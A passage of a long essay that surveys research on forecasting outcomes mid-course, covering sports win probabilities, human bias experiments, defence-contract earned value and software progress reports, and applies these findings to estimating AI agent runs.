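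Once a match is nearly decided, the crowd tends to keep its estimate too far from 0 or 1. Gauriot and Page found that prices in the last 15 minutes generally underrate the team that is ahead. Whelan found that bets on unlikely outcomes do increasingly badly as a match goes on, even for people who set their own odds, and suggests that traders overestimate the chance of a comeback. The late goals by outsiders in Angelini and colleagues also fit this pattern. Earlier in a match, typical errors are a few points at most.

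Gauriot and Page suggest that prices respond well to goals because goals are easy to notice and it is obvious which team they help. An AI agent's overseer can expect less help from events, because nothing announces a mistake such as a coding agent's wrong assumption in its third edit.

### How often a good forecast loses a lead

The no-drift property also determines how often a calibrated forecast looks safe and then fails. A forecast that starts at p and moves without jumps reaches a higher level x with probability p/x, and a share 1 − x of those that reach x still end in failure.

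In a two-team game, a team that starts with win probability p reaches x and then loses in a share p(1 − x)/x of games. Its opponent does so in a share (1 − p)(1 − x)/x. If neither team starts above x, these shares add up to 1/x − 1 for any p. This gives the 11% mentioned earlier for a level of 90%. The eventual loser reaches 75% at some point in a third of games, and 67% in half of them.

Real games fit this pattern. *A Paradox of Blown Leads* (Pipping and Wyner, 2025) examines 645 American football games played in the NFL since 2002 in which bookmakers rated the teams as nearly equal. In half of them, the loser had a win probability of 67% or higher at some point. The paper also discusses the 2023 Super Bowl, which the Philadelphia Eagles lost after their win probability peaked at 78.4%. By the formula, the loser gets that high in 27.6% of games. This is more than the 21.6% chance of losing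 from that one moment, because someone looking back has picked the highest moment of the whole game.

Fewer teams lose after reaching a given win probability if forecasts can jump past it. A touchdown might take a team from 80% straight to 97%, and a team at 97% loses less often than one at 90%. The formula then gives an upper limit, so if losing teams reach 90% more often than that limit, the forecasts are wrong.

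Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ran this test on the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published for regular-season games from 2018 to 2024. These come from statistical models, so the test concerns software and not a crowd. It covered 1,832 NFL games and 8,261 from the NBA, the American basketball league. In all but the most one-sided games, their results translate as follows:

| Highest chance the loser reached | Limit if calibrated | NFL | NBA |
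|---|---|---|---|
| 90.9% or more | 10% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| 95.2% or more | 5% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 99.0% or more | 1% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The NFL series passed Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's overall test. Its last row is a little suspicious, because 1.7% is about 31 games and the limit is 18, a larger excess than luck would usually produce. The NBA series clearly failed, because too many losing teams had at some point looked nearly certain to win. A discrepancy that large would also have been obvious in the NFL's 1,832 games, so the larger NBA sample doesn't explain the failure. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner say the model may be overconfident or may react too strongly to each score, but delays, rounding or smoothing in the published numbers could also be responsible.

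Researchers could apply the same test to anyone who repeatedly rates agent runs in progress, since it needs only the starting estimate, the highest estimate and the outcome of each run. It would catch raters whose estimates rise too high during a run, but a rater who always gave the base rate would pass.

### Many states, few outcomes

Many win-probability models learn from records of past games. Each play becomes one row of data, with the time, score, field position, and a label for whether the team went on to win. Sixteen years of NFL data contain 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games. Every row from one game has the same label, so if a team with a 10% chance wins by luck, all of its bad positions in that game are labeled as wins.

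Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) measured the effect of this problem in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*. Nobody knows the true probabilities in real football, so they invented a much simpler game. The ball starts at midfield and moves one line left or right with equal chance on each play. Reaching either end scores a point and returns the ball to the middle. After 56 plays, the higher score wins, and a coin flip decides ties. The true chance of winning from any position can be calculated exactly by working backwards from the final play.

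They then trained a standard machine-learning model on simulated games and measured how far its estimates were from the truth. For comparison, they trained the same model on plays from separate games, so that each play had its own outcome.

| Games | Plays recorded | Equivalent plays with separate outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 115,000 | 36,000 | 31% |
| 4,101 | 230,000 | 128,000 | 56% |
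| 8,202 | 459,000 | 387,000 | 84% |

The data from 4,101 games held about half the information you would expect from the number of plays. Halving the number of games cut the useful information by more than two thirds. Brill and colleagues expect the loss to be worse in real football, which has far more possible situations.

The intermediate states were still well worth keeping, because a model trained on every play did much better than one trained on a single play per game, and 128,000 is about 31 times the number of games. Different games pass through the same situations, and each game contributes only one row at any given moment, so the estimate for that moment rests on many separate outcomes. Repetition causes problems when the model pools neighbouring moments of the same game as if they were independent evidence.

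It also makes a model's uncertainty look too small. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to refit the model many times on random resamples of the data. When Brill and colleagues resampled individual plays, ranges that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling the plays within each game raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, the ranges had to average 6.3 percentage points wide, more than twice as wide as those from the first method. The researchers could make that adjustment only because they knew the true probabilities.

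Suppose a team has records of 50 finished agent runs with 200 steps each, which gives it 10,000 labelled states but only 50 outcomes. If about half the runs succeed, the standard error of the success rate is 7 percentage points, and treating the steps as independent would wrongly shrink it to 0.5. The extra steps can improve estimates for particular states, as they did in the simulated game, but only if different runs pass through comparable states. Runs on 50 unrelated tasks may hardly overlap. The team should also keep all the steps of a run together when it divides the data into training and test sets. Otherwise a model can score well by matching test steps to a run whose outcome was in its training data.

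Brill and colleagues suggest an alternative for football: estimate how each play changes the situation, then simulate the rest of the game. Each play then counts as a separate observation, but the model needs stronger assumptions about how the game works. Agent developers can instead collect new outcomes by rerunning the agent from saved states, where this is practical.

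## People asked for the odds in the middle of a contest

In a betting market, anyone who spots a bad price can make money by correcting it, but an agent's overseer is often one person whose estimate nobody corrects. In *Expectation formation in an evolving game of uncertainty*, Foster, Frijters and colleagues (2018) tested how well individuals judge a contest in progress. They used a computer game whose true odds they could calculate at any moment.

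The 239 participants, mostly students, each watched six animated races between five cars. They had earned money by doing sums, and before each race they divided it between a bet on their own car and its engine, which failed less often the more they spent on it. They also saw the car's overall odds at the start. The race paused after laps 3, 6 and 9 of 10, and each time they estimated how often their car would win if the race continued 1,000 times from that point. The researchers later simulated those continuations, which is the brute-force way of measuring a state's success probability.

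On average, participants gave their cars a 52% chance, while the simulations gave 43%. The curve that best fitted their answers was

stated chance = 0.738 × exp(−1.46 × (1 − p^0.223))

where p is the true chance. It gives these averages:

| True chance | Average stated chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 36% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 74% |

Cars with almost no hope looked like reasonable bets, and cars that were certain to win looked doubtful. (Foster and colleagues write that participants perceived a 50% chance as 70%. That can't be right if stated and true chances meet at about 60%, as their own plots show.)

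The flat curve alone doesn't prove that people were badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated person's answers will look too flat when plotted against the true chance if that person misses some of what matters. For example, someone who can't tell a 90% position from a 50% one should give both the same number, somewhere in between. A test of calibration would group the answers by stated chance instead. The nine-point gap between the averages is a clearer error, because a calibrated person's estimates should average out to the truth.

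Individual answers were also erratic, typically about 26 points from the fitted curve. An overseer whose estimates scattered that widely could easily rate a hopeless run above a promising one.

### Later stops and later races

Being closer to the finish seems to have improved people's estimates only a little. The plotted curves combine all three stops, so the evidence on how judgements changed during a race comes from regressions. For cars with the same true chance, the stated chance fell by about one percentage point per stop in the simpler models and three in the fullest. In the simplest version of the curve, the average rating of a car certain to win rose by eight or nine points between the first and last stops, but this rise disappeared when the researchers added all their data on participants' backgrounds and personalities.

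As participants played more races, their average stated chance moved towards the truth, falling by about one point per race, but the spread of individual answers did not shrink. They saw who won each race but never learned the simulated odds, so they had only six outcomes to learn from.

Average confidence rose from 68% at the start to 77% at the last stop of the last race. More confident people gave answers that followed the true chance more closely, but they were also more optimistic overall. A group of answers near 20% came from very confident people whose cars were almost certain to win.

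At each stop, people could abandon the bet and recover part of the stake. Among those who gave the same estimate of their chance of winning, people whose true chance was lower were more likely to quit. They may have noticed something about the race that they didn't include in their estimate, although rounded or careless estimates would produce the same pattern.

Everyone had money on their own car, so the experiment can't separate wishful thinking from misreading the race. Other studies have examined each error on its own.

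### Expecting a comeback to continue

When a basketball game is tied at the end of normal time, the teams play overtime. Morgulev, Voslinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Biased perceptions about momentum*, asked people to estimate each team's chance of winning overtime after one of them had come from behind. They questioned 107 fans and 73 current or former players, coaches and referees in their first study, and a more general sample of 250 people in their second. The scenarios were hypothetical, but a spectator would make the same kind of judgement in the middle of a game. Every participant saw some games as tables of the score over the last six minutes and others as one-sentence descriptions. They gave percentages for one format and picked the more likely winner for the other.

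Here are the average chances they gave the team that had come back, or, in the close game, the team that had scored last:

| Last minutes of normal time | First study, description | Second study, description | Second study, score table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close game | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| Comeback from 8 points down | 58% | 54% | 46% |
| Comeback from 16 points down | 59% | 59% | 45% |

Some of the same researchers had previously examined every overtime game in 11 NBA seasons. The team that came back to force overtime won 372 of 742, or 50.1%. The margin of error is under four percentage points, so a general advantage of eight or nine percentage points would have shown up. They also found no advantage after comebacks of eight points or more. If teams that fall behind are weaker on average, momentum could still be helping them by offsetting that weakness, but this wouldn't matter to someone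 who only wants to predict the winner.

Experience didn't correct the belief, as players, coaches and referees gave much the same estimates as fans. In the second study, the 123 fans rated the team that came back from 16 points down about 6.5 points higher than the 127 people with little interest in basketball did. Morgulev and colleagues suggest that commentators teach the idea of momentum, and that people see too few overtimes to learn otherwise.

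The way people learned about the comeback mattered more than their background. In the second study, people put the team's chances at 59% when they read a description of a 16-point comeback, and at 45% when they saw the same comeback in a table. Morgulev and colleagues think the description drew attention to the comeback, while the table showed a team that had trailed for nearly the whole period. Using a table doesn't reliably fix the problem, since it made people too pessimistic, and the fans and practitioners in the first study favoured the team in both formats. A short summary such as "the agent recovered from a broken build" may similarly lead an overseer to give the recovery too much weight.

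People also read momentum into a probability that someone else has calculated. In an experiment Sam Maglio describes in The Conversation, he and fellow marketing researcher Evan Polman visited sports bars in Wisconsin while the Chicago Blackhawks were in the ice hockey play-offs. They told half of the customers that the team's chance of reaching the final had risen from 10% to 20%, and the other half that it had fallen from 30% to 20%. Both stories were invented. Customers who heard that the chance had risen had higher expectations of success, although both groups were given the same current estimate. The customers were judging the rest of a tournament between games rather than during one.

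The bar experiment was one of ten, according to the University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?*. In another experiment, people at a farmers' market were more willing to choose an expensive bottle of wine when its risk of being spoiled had fallen from 20% to 15% than when it had risen from 10% to 15%. Maglio attributes this to people expecting a change to continue in the same direction.

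That expectation is a mistake if the forecast is calibrated, because a calibrated forecast has no predictable drift. It may be reasonable if the forecaster reacts too slowly, as football bettors may do when the favorite scores first. Momentum is also sometimes real. Morgulev and colleagues cite research in which men who had won their previous judo fight did better in the next one than opponents who had just lost.

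An overseer will often see how progress has changed but have no forecast. Suppose an agent has gone from passing 20 of 100 tests to passing 80 in an hour. That is good news, and at that rate it would finish in twenty minutes, but the last 20 tests may be the hard ones.

None of these experiments used agent runs. In a related experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked people after each of ten trials how accurate they expected an AI to be on the next. That design can show whether people read too much into a few recent successes, but not whether they extrapolate progress within a single unfinished task, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

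### Wanting one side to win

To test for wishful thinking, researchers have to randomly assign which outcome people want. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues flipped a coin to assign each of 269 students the red or the white team in a recorded college basketball game. Students would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by one point.

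Half of the students had to say which team would win, and 75% of them named their own. The others had to say which team was *more likely* to win, and only 49% named their own. The two questions offered the same choices and logically should get the same answer.

In a similar experiment with photographs from an obstacle race, the wording of the question affected only the answers of people who supported the runner who was behind. 82% of them named their own runner when asked who would win, but only 44% did when asked who was more likely to win. Supporters of the leader answered both questions alike, since the evidence already favored the runner they hoped would win. Some bias remained even when the question was about likelihood, since 44% of the trailing runner's supporters thought that runner was more likely to win, compared with only 15% of the leader's supporters.

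Park and colleagues argue that people take a request for a prediction as a request for a hunch, but think they should assess the evidence when asked for a likelihood. In a separate test, participants rated the prediction question as somewhat more about hunches than the likelihood question. So "How likely is it to succeed?" is probably a better question than "Will it succeed?" for an overseer with a stake in a struggling run.

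Feedback does not necessarily remove such optimism. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, asked American football fans to predict the winner and winning margin of every NFL game in the 2008 season. The fans made their predictions before the games and received small payments for accuracy. The 386 fans who answered in at least 14 of the 17 weeks predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, but those teams won only half of their games. The fans were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks.

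The fans' predictions for their favourite team's games became more closely correlated with the results as the season went on. They got better at telling wins from losses, but their bias remained. Their predictions for other games didn't improve. Any one fan may have found the bias hard to notice, because over a 16-game season it amounts to predicting about 11 wins and seeing eight.

Fans were about 16 percentage points more likely to pick a team to win if it was their favourite, even after Massey and colleagues controlled for team quality, bookmakers' expectations and how well fans knew each team. Fans were also more optimistic in weeks when they wanted the win more. But they were naming winners, the kind of question that produced the most bias in the coin-flip experiment. They might have looked less optimistic if they had stated probabilities.

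People who launch or pay for an agent want its run to succeed, much as software teams want their projects to finish on time. The experiments with teams and runners don't show how strongly that wish affects their estimates. Researchers could measure this effect by promising a random half of raters a bonus if the run succeeds, then comparing the two halves' estimates for the same partial trajectories.

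### Details that crowd out better evidence

Predicting the details of a game can make people worse at predicting who will win it. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games. Like the fans' forecasts, these predictions were about games that hadn't started. Participants who first predicted details, such as the final score or the number of hits each baseball team would get, were worse at picking the winner than those who only picked the winner.

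Kelly had some groups predict details with little bearing on the result, such as the temperature, to check whether the extra questions simply tired or distracted people. Other experiments varied the bonus for a correct answer, to check whether people were thinking too hard. Neither fatigue nor overthinking explained the harm. People who had predicted relevant details gave less weight to useful information, such as the teams' win-loss records and which team was playing at home. Kelly attributes this to the details coming to mind more easily afterwards, even though they revealed little about who would win. The harm therefore depended on the game, and the shift in what people relied on helped predict which games would show it.

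An agent run contains far more detail than a sports match, so an overseer who has just followed forty plausible edits may forget that agents usually fail at such tasks. Kelly's results suggest that writing down the base rate before opening the transcript could help, although the experiments tested only the order of questions about sport.

Studies of AI systems have tested a related question, whether more explanation helps people notice mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. An interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely changed their final accuracy. People supervising agents in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were likewise about equally confident on every task, even though they found defects much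 more often on some tasks than on others.

Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases where someone chose correctly before an AI suggested a wrong answer. When the suggestion came with a written explanation, people without AI experience trusted it in 73% of these cases, compared with 37% for people who had used AI before. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists rated an agent's plain-language accounts slightly higher than its code for raising their trust, though only ten people rated the accounts and eight rated the code.

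These studies concern answers and analyses that people could check, so they don't show whether detail distorts a forecast of an unfinished run. Kelly's design could easily be adapted to test this. One group of raters would estimate the chance of success from the task description, the agent's past success rate and the partial trajectory. A second group would see the same material but first predict which files the agent would edit next. If the second group's estimates followed the past success rate less closely and were less accurate, its raters would be making the same error.

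## Forecasting the final cost of defence contracts from work done so far

An overseer who worries about being swayed by detail could forecast with a formula that ignores nearly all of it. The US Department of Defense has used one for decades on multi-year contracts, such as those to develop new aircraft. The formula predicts a contract's final cost from how much work the contractor has finished and what that work has cost. Hundreds of these contracts have since ended, so researchers can compare the predictions with the actual final costs.

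The method is called earned value management. Before work starts, the contractor divides the job into small elements and gives each one a budget and a date. The contractor then counts each element's budget twice, as Christensen explains in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*: once on the date when the work should be finished, and once when it really is. This gives three running totals:

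- Planned value is the budget of all the work that should be finished by now.
- Earned value is the budget of all the work that is finished.
- Actual cost is what the finished work has cost.

Suppose the whole job has a budget of 100, and the contractor has finished work budgeted at 20 but spent 25 on it. The job is 20% complete, because earned value is 20% of the budget. The cost performance index is earned value divided by actual cost, 20/25 = 0.8, so each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work. The forecast, called the estimate at completion, adds the money already spent to the likely cost of the rest:

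estimate at completion = actual cost + (budget − earned value) / index = 25 + 80/0.8 = 125

This is the same as dividing the whole budget by the index. It assumes that the remaining work will go as badly as the work so far. If the index instead rises by 0.10 to 0.9 by the end, the job will cost 111, a modest overrun. If it falls by 0.10 to 0.7, the job will cost 143, a very large one.

### How a pattern in 155 contracts became a rule

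Managers long believed that the index settled once a contract was half complete, but nobody published a test of this before 1990. Christensen and Payne then examined seven aircraft programmes and found that, by one of the two definitions they tried, it settled when a contract was 20% complete.

Christensen and Heise (1993), in *Cost Performance Index Stability*, extended the test to 155 contracts from 44 programmes, including missiles, submarines and software. They called the index stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then to the end differed by less than 0.20. The index was stable from the halfway point in 153 contracts and from 20% completion in 134 (86%). It also tended to fall as the work went on.

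The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Christensen and Heise wrote that the index was stable from 20% "with a 95 percent confidence interval". That interval is for the average gap between the index's highest and lowest values, which was 0.115, give or take 0.012. It doesn't mean that 95% of contracts were stable, and 21 weren't. Nine years later, Christensen and Templin (2002) wrote in *EAC Evaluation Methods* that the gap had stayed below 0.20 in every contract, and that people usually take this to mean the index moves by no more than 0.10 from its value at 20%.

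But the index can fall by 0.19 and the gap will still be under 0.20. In the example above, the index could end anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0 and still count as stable, so the final cost could be anywhere from 100 to 167, which is too wide a range to be much use to a manager.

The rule nevertheless became policy. After cancelling the A-12 Navy bomber in 1991, the Pentagon required programme offices to justify any cost forecast lower than the one based on the index. The cost guide from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, still repeats the rule. According to GAO's *Project Future Performance*, the index varies by less than 10% once a programme is 20% complete and usually gets worse, so the forecast based on it is a best case.

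### Why later studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "stable". Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, applied several definitions to the same 209 contracts. Here are the shares that counted as stable under two of them:

| Work complete | Highest and lowest values within 0.20 | Within 0.10 of the final value from here on |
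|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 40% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 76% |
| 70% | 99% | 89% |
| 80% | 99% | 96% |

The left column matches Christensen and Heise's result almost exactly. The right column is closer to what managers think the rule means, and that version holds for little more than half of the contracts at 20% complete. Many of the others must have drifted slowly in one direction, by more than 0.10 but less than 0.20.

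Even these figures leave out some of the hardest cases. Petter and colleagues removed 165 contracts whose budgets had been reset partway because the work could no longer meet the original target. Excluding them makes technical sense, since a reset restarts the measurements. But nobody can predict which contracts will need a reset, so a manager whose contract is 20% complete doesn't know whether the rule applies to it.

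Christensen and Templin applied the stricter definition to 240 contracts and still found the rule confirmed, because they tested only the average change. In contracts that finished before 1992, the index moved by an average of 0.085 after the 20% point. That is below 0.10, but many of those contracts could still have moved by more than 0.10. In the 41 contracts under way at the end of 1991, the average change was 0.117, so the rule failed even this lenient test.

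Civilian projects fit the rule less well. According to Petter and colleagues, Henderson and Zwikael (2008) studied small construction and technology projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, and found that the index often settled only after 80% of the work. Clayson, Thal and White (2018), in *Cost performance index stability*, examined 136 projects to clean up polluted sites. In half of them, the index had settled by 12%, 24% or 41%, depending on the definition. The 12% figure is the least meaningful because it marks when the index first came within 0.10 of its final value, even if it later moved away. Clayson and colleagues prefer the definition that gives 41%, because it accounts for later movements and a manager can apply it as a band around the current value. They also rejected the 20% rule in a formal test.

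The index seems to settle earlier in larger projects. Among the clean-up projects, it typically settled at 19% completion for those with budgets of $100 million or more, and at 60% for smaller ones. Clayson and colleagues suggest that large projects attract more experienced contractors. Averaging may also contribute, since one botched element moves the index much further in a project with only thirty elements. If so, the rule would be least reliable for small jobs, and most agent tasks are small.

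The most pessimistic result comes from *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025), which followed 27 development contracts that each lasted at least five years. The average forecast from the index missed the final cost by more than 10% until the work was about 70% complete, and for most of that time it was too low. In earlier studies of mixed contracts, this point came at 50% and 55%. Part of the difference comes from the type of work, because the older study's figure for development contracts alone was 60%.

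Vuu and colleagues measured errors in cost, whereas the other studies measured changes in the index. A cost forecast can be wrong even when the index is stable, because customers often add work to a contract. If the budget in the example grows from 100 to 120 and the index stays at 0.8 throughout, the final cost will be 150, whereas the forecast at 20% was 125.

### A steady index can still be a poor forecast

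The index settles largely because it is cumulative, as Christensen and Heise acknowledge. Each new month has less effect on the growing total. At the halfway point, the job with a budget of 100 has earned 50 and spent 62.5, which gives an index of 0.8. The final index will be within 0.10 of that if the second half of the work, measured separately, has an index between 0.62 and 1.03. The cumulative figure would therefore count as stable even if the contractor became far worse, or improved enough to finish the remaining work under budget.

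Efficiency over shorter periods was very unstable. When Christensen and Heise calculated the index separately for each three-month period, it met their definition of stability after the halfway point in only 6% of contracts, compared with 32% for six-month periods. Yet GAO reports that three-month averages predicted final costs better than six- or twelve-month ones, especially in the middle of a programme. This can happen when the shorter average reflects a change that the longer one hides.

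None of these stability tests asks how well someone could do without looking at the contract at all. Christensen and Templin's figures make it possible to work this out for the 147 contracts that finished before 1992. The index averaged 0.996 at 20% complete and 0.951 at the end. The standard deviations, which measure how widely contracts were spread around those averages, were 0.109 and 0.102, and the standard deviation of the change between the two points was 0.112. The typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) are then:

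| Forecast of the final index, made at 20% complete | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The contract's own index, unchanged | 0.12 |
| The contract's own index, minus the average fall of 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 0.951 for every contract | 0.10 |
| The best weighted mix of the contract's index and the average | 0.09 |

At this stage, a contract's own record was a slightly worse guide than the average of all contracts. The record isn't worthless, though. The correlation r between the early and final index follows from

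0.112² = 0.109² + 0.102² − 2r × 0.109 × 0.102

which gives about 0.44, and that is why mixing the two does best. The comparison flatters the average somewhat, because nobody knew it was 0.951 until the contracts had ended. It also covers contracts of every kind, while managers mostly need the rule for those already in trouble, and these may behave differently. Still, a forecaster at 20% should start from the base rate and let the contract's own figures move the estimate only part of the way.

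The right base rate for overruns is hard to find. Christensen's 64 contracts overran by 18% on average, and the 147 contracts by 6.5%. Both samples came from the same Pentagon database, but Christensen chose the 64 by judgement.

### The A-12

The A-12 was to be a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the contract to develop it. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The companies would have to pay any costs above the ceiling.

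The Pentagon had an office that checked cost forecasts on large contracts, but secrecy rules kept it from reviewing the A-12 contract until March 1990. Abba (2026), who was one of the office's senior analysts, recounts in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that a colleague reported the contract was a disaster on the day he gained access to the data. The head of the office, Gary Christle, confirmed the analysis and told his superiors that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

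The contractors' own reports supported him. Christensen gives the figures for April 1990, when the work was 37% complete and the index had averaged 0.77 for more than two years. The contractors had already overspent by $459 million but predicted a final overrun of $354 million, so they expected to recover $105 million. To do that, they would have had to complete the remaining work at an index of about 1.04.

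Their prediction kept the cost safely below the ceiling. These figures imply a budget of a little over $4 billion, so the estimates of the development cost compare roughly as follows:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimated final cost |
|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | Contractors | $4.4–4.5 billion |
| April 1990 | Budget divided by the index | $5.2–5.4 billion |
| March 1990 | Pentagon cost office | at least $5.8 billion |
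| January 1991 | Contractors | $5.4 billion |
| January 1991 | Navy | $7.5 billion |

The last two figures come from GAO's *Naval Aviation*. The Pentagon cancelled the aircraft that month, so nobody knows what it would have cost. The companies abandoned their forecast and ended up close to what the index had implied nine months earlier, but without a final cost we can't tell whether the index was right.

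Officials had some reason to ignore the warning. The Navy's officials found Christle's briefing compelling, but they pointed out that he had only just seen the data and didn't know the programme in detail. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, thought him very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Betti telephoned the heads of both companies instead. General Dynamics admitted that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100–300 million but said it could absorb that, and McDonnell Douglas said costs would stay below the ceiling. On 26 April the Secretary of Defense announced that the programme would continue. On 1 June the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late, the overrun was more than they could absorb, and the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

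Betti had preferred the judgment of people who knew the project to a formula, but in this case their knowledge mostly gave them reasons for hope. The two partners had agreed to split profits and losses equally, yet for the quarter ending in June 1990 General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas had assumed that cost-cutting would succeed and that the government would pay claims the companies had not yet submitted. The Inspector General considered the savings vague and unsupported.

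A Navy inquiry later concluded that the contractors' control systems were excellent and that analysts had read the trends correctly, but managers hadn't relied on the reports. One admiral had held back bad cost figures so that they wouldn't distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

### Whether other managers were as optimistic

Chester Beach, who led the Navy's inquiry, suspected that the same culture existed elsewhere in the Pentagon. Christensen tested this on 64 completed contracts by comparing the final overruns that contractors and government managers had projected with the overruns already incurred at the time. *SCI based EAC Upper Bound to Final Cost* (Christensen, 2004) recounts that understated estimates were common across the department.

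Christensen's other analysis, of 64 contracts, gives reason to doubt projections that a contract will recover from an overrun. At every stage from 10% to 70% complete, the average final overrun was significantly larger than the average overrun to date. The best contract finished 3% under budget and the worst 109% over. Because the test compares averages, it suggests that a recovery is unlikely but doesn't rule one out. Abba and Christle themselves told Christensen that managers had reversed overruns when they paid attention early.

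In another GAO example, the contractor for an airborne laser programme had already overspent by almost $300 million but predicted that the programme would finish with no overrun. GAO's forecasts of the overrun ranged from $400 million to nearly $1 billion.

These people had more at stake than the students who hoped to win a candy bar on a basketball game. A programme can lose its funding over a realistic estimate, and Christensen and Templin say this is why managers don't always tolerate one. On the A-12, an estimate above the ceiling would also have reduced the payments the companies received while they worked. Auditors later found that the companies had overbilled the government by $174 million because they hadn't used an acceptable estimate. So the evidence shows that managers with a stake in the estimate underestimate costs, but we can learn much less from it about how well a disinterested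 expert would do with the same information.

Such an expert might sometimes forecast better than the formula. A contractor may know that the expensive tooling is already paid for, or that a supplier has just gone bankrupt, and neither fact appears in the index. GAO recommends testing this kind of judgment by dividing the remaining work by the remaining money, which gives the efficiency the contractor now needs to finish within budget. In the first example this is 80/75, or 1.07, against 0.8 so far. If the needed efficiency is well above the achieved one, there should be evidence for the expected improvement. An overseer could ask for similar evidence from an agent that has used half its budget on a quarter of the task.

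A published forecast can also change the result it predicts. The average index fell by 0.045 after the 20% point on contracts that finished before 1992, but by only 0.013 on contracts that started later. Christensen and Templin suggest that the shock of the cancellation made cost control more serious. Their evidence is thin, because the final index was not significantly better in the later group. That group also includes only contracts that started and finished within about a decade, which leaves out the long ones that Vuu and colleagues found hardest to forecast.

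### When earned value is itself a judgement

The formula doesn't use anyone's opinion about the future, but it depends on an honest count of the work done. Defence contracts protect this count in several ways. The contractor prices each element before starting it, so nobody can decide afterwards that an easy part was worth more. The reported data must come from the systems the contractor uses to manage the work, and government reviewers check that those systems meet a common standard. Even so, Christensen discarded data from before the 10% point as unreliable, because a contractor could need a year to show that its system complied.

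The safeguards can fail when payment depends on measured progress. GAO's *Navy Contracting* (1986) found that the builder of the Trident submarines had inflated its progress reports to be paid earlier. Inflated progress raises earned value without raising cost, so the index looks better and the forecast falls.

Honest reports can have the same effect if finished work turns out to be faulty. *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* (Warburton, 2010) models projects in which reviewers reject a share of the completed activities and the team has to repair them. Suppose a quarter of the 20 units earned in the first example is defective. The true earned value is then 15, the index is 0.6, and discovering the defects raises the forecast from 125 to 167. Software teams face this problem whenever they report how much of their own work is complete, as does anyone who marks an agent's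 subgoals complete before a later step has tested them.

Earned value also measures whether the contractor did the planned work, not whether the product will be good enough. By late 1990 the government's official estimate for the A-12 was about $5.5 billion. The Inspector General considered even that far too low because it assumed the Navy would accept an aircraft that missed its specifications, including the contract's weight limit.

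## Software teams reporting how far along they are

Software teams often report a percentage complete without a fixed scale to measure it against. Defence contractors have such a scale because they price every element of a job before they start it. GAO's *Statusing Progress* warns that a software team can call a five-day activity 80% complete when it has left all the difficult work for the last day. The percentage means less for longer activities. GAO accepts "25% complete" as a workable estimate for a four-day activity but calls it entirely ambiguous for a fifty-day one.

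Software teams' progress reports on long projects often go wrong in the same way, which managers call the 90% syndrome. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe a project that reaches about 90% completion on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. A senior manager told them that products at one company took 225% of the projected time on average, and that this figure typically varied by 85 percentage points either way.

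### Why the reports stall

In *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, Abdel-Hamid (1988) simulated a NASA software project and traced the syndrome to two causes acting together. The team underestimates the job at the start and can't see its real progress well enough to notice the mistake.

Suppose a team believes a job contains 100 units of work when it really contains 150. The team completes 10 units a week and estimates its progress by dividing the work done by the total it knows about. After week 9 it begins testing, which uncovers another 10 units each week until the team has found all 50 missing units.

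| Week | Work done | Total the team knows about | Reported progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 91% | 67% |
| 12 | 120 | 130 | 92% | 80% |
| 14 | 140 | 150 | 93% | 93% |
| 15 | 150 | 150 | 100% | 100% |

From week 9 to week 14, the team has exactly 10 known units left each week. It can sincerely promise six times to finish the following week, but only the sixth promise is right.

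The low first estimate would do less harm if the team could see in week 3 that it had built only a fifth of the product. But Abdel-Hamid (1990) explains in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* that software is intangible for most of its development, so teams tend to measure early progress by the effort they have spent. A programmer who can't tell whether a program is 40% or 50% written divides the time worked by the time budgeted. The resulting reports just repeat the plan, and the error becomes visible when the budget is nearly gone. *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model* (Neimeier, 1994) cites a book by Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick that says this happens at about 80% completion, when the team tests the parts together.

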